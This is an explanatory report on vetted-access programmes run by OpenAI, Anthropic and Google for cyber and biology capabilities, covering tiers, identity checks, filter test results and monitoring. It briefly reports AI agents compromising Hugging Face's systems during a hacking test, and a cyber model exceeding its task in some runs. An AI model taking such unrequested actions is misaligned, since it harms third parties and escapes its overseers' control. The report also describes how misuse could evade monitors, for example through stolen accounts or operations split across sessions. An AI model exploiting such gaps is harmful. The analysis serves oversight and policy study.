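# Vetted access to hazardous AI capabilities: who gets in, who decides and whether it works

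## What vetted access is and why developers use it

Under vetted access, an AI developer gives a hazardous capability only to users whose identity, affiliation or purpose it has checked. Everyone else gets the model with that capability blocked, or cannot use the model at all. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for biological research. Anthropic, which makes Claude, opened one for cybersecurity in April 2026.

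Somebody gives a model the source code of a program, points to a suspected flaw and asks for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working attack which demonstrates that an intruder could get in. A security team would use the exploit to tell real dangers from false alarms and decide what to patch first, while a criminal would use it to break in. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model on 3 September, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the settings an ordinary user gets and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a permission that OpenAI reserves for defenders it has verified. The model and the request are the same in both cases, but OpenAI knows more about the verified user.

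### Why developers do not simply refuse everyone

Finding and exploiting software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come before a responsible patch or before a break-in. In biology, advice on a failed experiment with a respiratory virus is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to somebody building a weapon. A developer who looks only at the text of a request usually has to guess the user's intent.

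Developers make that guess largely with safeguard classifiers, automated filters that detect hazardous requests or answers and block or reroute them. A stricter filter usually lets through fewer harmful answers but wrongly refuses more harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured this for Astra, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, and those are the easy cases. A virologist whose work is dual-use can expect more refusals, because OpenAI's classifiers deliberately block much of that work unless the user belongs to an access programme.

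Security staff face the same problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, warned that the new checks would at first cause more friction than the company wants and could slow or stop legitimate defensive work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security.

A blanket refusal also stops only the people who depend on that developer's model, and attackers may be able to use another. The main worry is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run without the developer's control and retrain until the model no longer refuses. When OpenAI launched its cyber programme in February 2026, it expected many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have the best tools first. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to its models.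 The argument is also weaker as long as no freely available model comes close to the restricted one, because a refusal then does hold attackers back and every exemption is a possible way in for them. Vetting is worth that risk only if checks on people separate defenders from attackers better than filters on text can.

### Capability, filters and exemptions

The word "restricted" can describe three quite different facts about a model.

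Capability is what the model can do without restrictions. A developer can reduce it, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data, but then defenders lose it too. Astra's capability is high. OpenAI's experts set it to work on a widely used web browser, gave it no hints, and monitored it only for safety. After 29 hours it had a chain of exploits that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The build it attacked lacked some of the usual defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

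OpenAI uses several layers of filters to determine which requests get an answer, but the model retains the underlying capability. OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and if they detect a pattern that suggests a harmful answer, the system holds back the text until it has gone through a second check. Across all conversations, a fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology, chemistry or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which compares each answer with OpenAI's catalogue of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

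Exemptions determine for whom the filters loosen, and this is the control that vetting governs. An exemption is partial. OpenAI keeps monitoring verified users, and on a separate set of advanced cyber requests, which go beyond what Daybreak Blue is meant to permit, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with that permission. For the work the permission does cover, OpenAI's figures show how much the exemption matters:

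| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorised mock attacks) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An ordinary user who tried both models would conclude that Astra is slightly worse at hacking, when it is actually better. Trying the public version of a model reveals a lot about its filters but very little about the capability behind them. This matters for risk because an attacker who takes over a verified account gets the capability shown in the Daybreak Blue column, and OpenAI counts stolen trusted identities among the threats it plans for. OpenAI took these measurements itself, on tasks it chose. They are good evidence that the permission changes what a user gets, but they don't measure whether the right people hold it.

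### From staged release to structured access

Developers were withholding parts of their models well before those models could hack. In 2019 OpenAI trained its text generator GPT-2 in several sizes and at first published only the smaller ones, believing they would write less convincing fake news. This became the standard example of staged release, in which a developer releases a technology in steps and watches for harm between them.

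*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explained that the method was crude because the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed starting from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can keep the file, let people use the tool, and control which uses are allowed. Sharing part of the file gives no such control. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

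Shevlane called his alternative structured access. The developer typically keeps the model on its own servers and imposes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Vetting is a procedural use control. For example, a developer can keep a language model out of medical diagnosis by turning away customers who want to diagnose patients, without having to remove medicine from the training data. OpenAI already worked roughly this way with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It approved users individually and sorted uses into those it generally considered safe, those it forbade, and those it would judge case by case.

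Vetted access depends on keeping the model on servers the developer controls. A developer that finds it has admitted the wrong customer can withdraw permission the same day, but it cannot withdraw a model that has been downloaded.

### Where vetted access sits in safety frameworks

Large AI developers now publish safety frameworks that commit them to precautions once a model reaches certain levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model below High needs no special safeguards under the framework. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Once a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI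 has committed to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Vetted access belongs between ordinary release and that halt, under the name "trust-based access". For every plausible route from a malicious user to a catastrophe, OpenAI has to establish at least one of these claims:

- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model.
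- Usage monitoring: monitors will stop misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access will not use it in a way that creates the risk.

To support the claim about trust, OpenAI lists know-your-customer checks (verifying who a customer is), measures to stop banned users from returning under new accounts, and conditions that vary by customer, such as usage limits. To test robustness, it proposes red-teaming by experts and machines, public bounties for breaking the safeguards, and benchmark scores. Most of these tests can produce results before release. The only test it proposes for trust is to expand access gradually and watch for abuse, which provides evidence only after the admitted users have had the capability for a while.

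The company makes the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under the name Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models in this class before any general release. Anthropic used vetting in place of filters that were not yet good enough, whereas OpenAI's programme uses it to loosen filters that the company considers good enough for the public. A failure of vetting is more serious in Anthropic's arrangement because there are fewer other safeguards, although the smaller number of users makes each one easier to check.

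### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, the threshold at the upper end of its framework. A model meets this threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra does meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

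The evidence for the Critical label is strong but not unanimous. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break the browser described above and gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Irregular, an outside firm that tests the hacking ability of AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its suite of real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the more cautious reading and applied the label.

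OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra broadly but held back the capability that had earned the label. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first, on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers would follow within days. Fortune (2026) reported that approved Daybreak customers could use Astra for common defensive tasks, but only certain partners got its most advanced cyber abilities. *Path to Astra* describes those partners as a small group of alpha testers and says wider defensive access will follow through Daybreak Blue. The 92% in the system card therefore measures a permission that most verified defenders did not yet have for Astra on release day.

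It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept to its own framework. The 2025 text called for a halt in development until the company had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and the company expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were still unspecified. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the revision as a plan. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but smaller-scale work continued. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the missing safeguards in the 25 days between its first warning and its announcement of 1 September. *Path to Astra* states what the safeguards must achieve, but it sets no pass mark that an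 outsider could use to check the claim.

Vetting addresses only part of the danger that OpenAI described. The company wanted protection against malicious users and also against Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The second danger had materialized shortly before, when OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. Checking a customer's identity can't prevent such actions, so OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra's reasoning and actions, even for verified users.

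## How today's access programmes work

Anthropic has published the rules of its cybersecurity programme in enough detail to follow an application from start to finish, and most of the steps have a counterpart at OpenAI.

### From a refused request to a working permission

For some users, the process starts with a warning or a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a request for a proof-of-concept exploit against a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An unverified user may get a warning that OpenAI has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to the access programme. Or the model may decline to write the exploit and offer something safer, such as a script that checks whether a site runs the flawed version.

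Applicants have to prove their identity. According to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's help page for its cybersecurity programme, individuals need a passport, driving licence or other government photo card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applies once, through an administrator who gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI has used automated identity checks for individuals since February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

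The applicant then describes their security work and what they want the model for. OpenAI asks for much the same and also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A description proves little by itself, because anybody can write a plausible one. For its higher tiers, Anthropic also asks for documents, preferably ones it can check against an independent source such as a public registry. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

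Both companies set login rules to keep thieves out of approved accounts. For its lowest tier, Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and new API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a login, and a stolen key works until it expires or somebody cancels it. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic also requires a second factor that a fake login page cannot capture, and it stops accepting long-lived keys. OpenAI gave individual users until 1 September to set up a physical security key.

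Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on keys by keeping a customer's workspace inactive until the settings comply. For other controls, such as the background checks required for its higher tiers, Anthropic asks the customer itself to attest that they are in place.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks, though high demand was delaying middle-tier decisions in early December. After approval, most large customers don't get access until an administrator assigns the permission to particular workspaces or roles, but on Anthropic's Team plan everybody in the organisation gets it automatically. One person's identification and one business check can therefore unlock the capability for colleagues whom Anthropic has never checked individually.

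Once the permission is active, the filters loosen for the tasks the tier covers. Anthropic stores prompts and answers so that automated systems can search them for misuse, and by default people review what those systems flag. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Legitimate users can also lose access. In 2026 an error at OpenAI forced some users of its cyber programme to verify themselves again. The company apologised, but it judged the new applications under its current requirements and did not promise to restore anyone's access.

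### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026 Anthropic ran two access programmes. Project Glasswing covered the Claude Mythos models, the company's strongest for cybersecurity, while the original Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals. On 6 October Anthropic merged them into one with three tiers, as CNA reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. By then Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified software flaws.

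Every tier includes all three families of models. The tiers differ in how far the filters loosen, how many people may use the permission and how much an applicant has to prove.

**Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking and ranking software flaws. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply. It is the only tier open to individuals, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* says individual researchers should have a record of reporting flaws. Nobody needs this tier to review their own code or patch a known flaw, because Anthropic's public models already do that.

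Anthropic expects many companies to qualify, and one early member was an ordinary software business that builds internal websites for employers. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) announced on 28 October that the firm had joined through Defense Access. Its security team uses the models to look for flaws in its own platform, and the firm says it keeps customers' data out of the tests.

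**Red Team Access** adds authorised penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people. Anthropic asks different applicants for different evidence:

- A security testing firm needs one credential in its own name. It can show a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or authority to assign CVE numbers.
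- A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.
- A company's own red team has to document the company's security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's skill through certificates, public research or a redacted report.
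- A government red team provides similar evidence about the team and its authorisation, but not about a wider security programme.

Applicants who meet these conditions may still be rejected. Most of the documents show that an organisation exists and that its people can do the work, which may also be true of malicious applicants. A credit for finding a flaw, for example, shows skill but not good faith. The requirement for prior authorisation addresses misuse more directly, but Anthropic only asks applicants to confirm that they obtain it, so its effectiveness depends largely on their honesty.

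**Specialized Access** has the fewest filters. It is for teams that test systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank payment networks. An organisation must show that it has authority to test such systems and list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most operators need only the defensive tools. Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together, and each can have up to 25 users. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new approval for the models they already used.

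In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Filters in the Red Team tier still block attempts to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. The biology filters are unchanged in all three tiers.

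The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows the company to refuse organisations whose main business is not cyber defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could divert the capability or whether a country's laws could force the customer to hand over access. It takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, because they are more likely to pass the capability on.

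By default the permission covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use it for clients must seek separate approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Between late October and early December, Anthropic also began taking applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Those customers would get the loosened model without passing any of Anthropic's checks.

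### What the filters stop at each tier

Anthropic tested whether its filters behave differently from tier to tier. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. The model tried each of ten challenges five times under each setting. Help Net Security reported the results:

| Filter setting | Runs blocked | Runs successful |
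|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The developer ran this test itself, and it tested only the filters. No impostor tried to get through the identity checks. The results do give some idea of what an impostor would gain. Most operations of this kind would fail with a Defense account, but the filters would make little difference with a Red Team account. Opus 5.5 succeeded 34 times out of 50 (68%) with a Red Team account, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that it succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards at all.

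Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can share these skills safely with more defenders. The results support that for the Defense tier, although all four runs that the filters didn't stop succeeded. For the Red Team tier, they imply that safety depends almost entirely on admitting the right organisations and catching misuse afterwards. The sample is also small, since five attempts at the same challenge are less informative than five separate challenges. The test did not measure how often the Defense filters interrupt permitted work, which Anthropic warns may still happen.

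By mid-November Anthropic had added Mythos 5.2, which all three tiers now include, so even the lowest tier gives vetted users a stronger model than it did in October. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the same benchmark, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can use the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has filters that limit what it does in risky areas.

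### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI has changed the names and levels of its programme several times. The programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. In April OpenAI set out to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest levels. That model refused fewer legitimate security requests, and OpenAI had trained it to analyse compiled software without the source code. In May OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for users who passed stronger checks.

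OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced the present structure in August, with two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders. It provides general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with filters adjusted for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware and testing patches. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply. In September, developers who requested Daybreak Blue by its model name still got GPT-5.6 Sol by default, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*, although OpenAI had already released Astra.

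Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including penetration testing and exploit development. Users admitted to it get different filters and models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic gives every tier the same models. However, eSecurity Planet reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* that one of the specially trained models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws in an open-ended search and writing them up. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

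On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI rates it Critical. The company says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to them over the following weeks.

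The new model came with tighter controls. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists monitoring designed for cyber tasks, limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, and a check on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. By default, the model accepts requests from software only if they come from approved networks, so a stolen key has little use elsewhere. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its task in 0.07% of graded runs when it had no safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. These figures don't measure misuse by customers.

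OpenAI's usage agreement limits Daybreak to systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI also forbids members to connect Daybreak to products for their own customers. Companies that lack the staff to use such models can hire a security firm instead. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partner firms that operate the restricted models on a client's behalf, an arrangement much like Anthropic's managed services.

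### Google's Fairwind

Google at first restricted both who could use its cybersecurity model and how they could use it. In July 2026 it offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and fixes software flaws, to governments and trusted partners, but only inside CodeMender, its automated code-repair system. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that this made it easy to allow defensive functions and disable others (*Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, 2026). In Google's own tests the model had produced a fully reliable exploit that could run code on a remote machine, so Google was relying on CodeMender to keep users from abilities the model had.

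The Fairwind Program, which Google opened on 2 September, does this on a larger scale. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access for governments and trusted partners. It combines CodeMender with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and had more than 650 partners at launch, according to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*. Google began with government agencies, national cyber authorities, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms, but not individual researchers. Members must restrict the tools to their own security, incident response or penetration-testing teams and use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

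A few weeks later Google began to rely more on vetting. It gave Gemini 4 Argon, a general frontier model, first to selected defenders in Fairwind without the usual guardrails, as Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Google also gave cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon when it announced the model on 29 October, according to Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026).

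| Access tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No penetration testing |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised mock attacks, exploit development | Filters still block ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems |
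| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems | Review jointly with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying alone | General models with filters adjusted for defence | No use in customer-facing products |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved customers | Specially trained cyber models | Limits on requests that could severely harm infrastructure |
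| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms and other partners | Cyber models inside CodeMender; early access to Argon for some | Internal security teams only |

### Programmes for the life sciences

Permission for cyber work does not carry over to biology. In Anthropic's public Fable models, filters block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered free and discounted plans to laboratories whose lead researcher had verified their position, but this verification did not unlock the restricted capability, and biologists and chemists were kept on the less capable Opus models.

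Anthropic was then setting up a separate route to its Mythos models, in partnership with the US government, and had enrolled the first participants. By November, Anthropic was taking applications under the name Life Sciences Verification Program. The difference between the public and restricted versions depends heavily on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research on a computer, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the filtered public version, scored 74.6%. Vetted access therefore adds little for general scientific computing, but it matters for scientists who work in sensitive fields.

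OpenAI's biology programme serves a similar purpose. Both companies look at the applicant's institution and its biosafety controls, meaning the equipment, training and procedures that keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory. Checking the institution makes more sense in biology than in cybersecurity. A capable hacker can work alone with a laptop, but most virology needs a laboratory, materials and colleagues, all of which an institution can supervise.

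Biosafety controls govern organisms, so they don't cover the information a model supplies. A researcher at a well-run laboratory can read an answer at work, then use it elsewhere or pass it on. Vetting the institution makes this less likely only if the institution also supervises how its staff use the model.

### Monitoring and zero data retention

Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. Automated filters can still check each exchange as it happens. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that such checks miss the most sophisticated misuse, because an attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts. Mapping a network, testing a password and writing a small program could each look like routine work in separate requests. Stolen logins are also hard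 to spot unless the developer can compare current activity with that customer's normal use.

When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had zero data retention. It then deletes the data automatically unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. OpenAI had said in April that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

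Data retention causes difficulties for regulated businesses. They may have to tell their customers that another company now holds the data, change contracts, and make sure nobody without permission reads legal files or drug safety reports.

Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced on 1 September. Customers would keep the records in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

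Anthropic had hoped to make the system broadly available in the autumn, but it was still not generally available in early December. Until it is, organisations exempt from data retention can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without any stored records. By Anthropic's own reasoning, these customers have both looser filters and weaker detection. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, only customers with the exemption can join the programme, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged activity that the programme normally requires.

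The new system would close part of this gap, because the records would exist and software could search them over time. It would also make the customer responsible for investigating, since alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the customer then has to find staff to handle the alerts. This should work well against an outsider with a stolen login, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to act. It offers much less protection if the customer's own security team is responsible for the misuse, because the alerts may go to the people who caused them.

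## The case for starting with a few chosen defenders

The programmes described so far take applications, but Anthropic itself picked the first fifty or so organisations for Project Glasswing. There is a serious argument that this protects everybody left out better than equal access would, even though it looks unfair to them.

### Why a short head start could protect everyone

Many devices run the same code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, gives the example of wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. Glasswing's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge security certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The fix for such a flaw has to be written only once, and it then protects every device that installs the update, including those whose owners have no connection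 to Anthropic.

Suppose that attackers and maintainers get such a model on the same morning. An attacker can find a flaw and use it that afternoon. The maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Equal access favours attackers for as long as there are old flaws left to find, and there are plenty. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. A head start, meaning the time defenders have a capability before attackers get an equivalent one, lets maintainers do this slower work first.

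Only a few organisations can change this kind of code at its source. Admitting a thousand more users would add many people who can find flaws in a major operating system but hardly anyone who can ship a fix. Each new account would also be one more for an attacker to steal.

If the wait is short, the people left out lose little. In June, Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models this strong within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The signatories of an open letter from August, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, call this period a "defenders' window" (Otto, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, 2026). Many of them sell AI or security products, so their agreement is weak evidence of how long the window will last.

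### The theory of differential access

The researchers who coined the term "differential access" in 2025 define it in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, as a strategy to tilt the cybersecurity balance towards defence. Developers tend to decide who gets a capability by asking how much harm it could do. Under differential access they also ask which defenders could use it safely and how much good that would do. The theory describes three approaches, which shade into one another:

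- **Promote access** suits low-risk capabilities. The developer spreads them as widely as possible, for instance by publishing the model or subsidising its use.
- **Manage access** suits medium risks. The developer checks customers and gives the more trusted ones fewer restrictions.
- **Deny by default** is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the hacking strength of a state. Only a few defenders get in.

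To choose between them, a developer compares the model with human experts on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area of hacking, so a model that is mediocre at most tasks but matches a state at one counts as state-level.

The theory ranks defenders by how much others depend on them and by how well they can use and protect a powerful tool. Makers of operating systems and security products usually score high on both, so they come first. People depend heavily on their water utility, but it may have nobody who can run the model or keep intruders out of its account. It benefits more if its software suppliers get access, or if a trusted operator uses the model to test its systems.

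Keeping defenders out is also risky, because if a hostile state steals a model or builds its own, everyone denied access faces attacks they had no chance to prepare for. Under this theory, developers therefore start with a small group and admit more defenders as old flaws are fixed.

### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

Glasswing comes close to denying access by default. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, naming itself and eleven others as launch partners. Three of the eleven run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two are security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.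 Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

At first, partners could not share their findings freely. By late May, Anthropic had loosened the rules so that they could tell regulators and open-source maintainers more, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw until they know about it.

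On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, the rollout then paused after a federal decision barred foreign nationals from using the models.

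Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how, in August, the company began to extend the model's benefits without admitting more people. It did this through security products that run the model in the background and give customers only a result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) then announced the October merger, which opened the Mythos models to any security team that qualifies.

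### What the partners found

The figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws covers April to July. It comes from 33 reports in a survey that only some partners answered, and ETV Bharat notes that respondents sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, have so far been rated high or critical.

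CNA reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. With roughly 200 partners, that would mean the organisations that didn't answer found nearly as many flaws, on average, as those that did. That is possible, but partners that had found many flaws had more reason to reply.

The total also includes flaws of very different public value. Help Net Security describes the 129,000 as flaws in the partners' own systems. A fix to a web browser protects everyone who uses it, while a fix to a bank's internal software protects the bank and its customers. The head-start argument is about flaws in widely used software such as browsers, and Anthropic has not published how many of those the total includes.

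Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest example. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. This result at least compares the restricted model with an older one on similar code, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

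### Finding is faster than fixing

Punto Informatico (2026), an Italian technology site, reports that over 9,300 patches had been released by October. That is equal to about 7% of the roughly 134,500 flaws. The ratio is rough, because one patch can close several flaws and partners may not have reported every patch.

The figures for Anthropic's own open-source scans are more detailed. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

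| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

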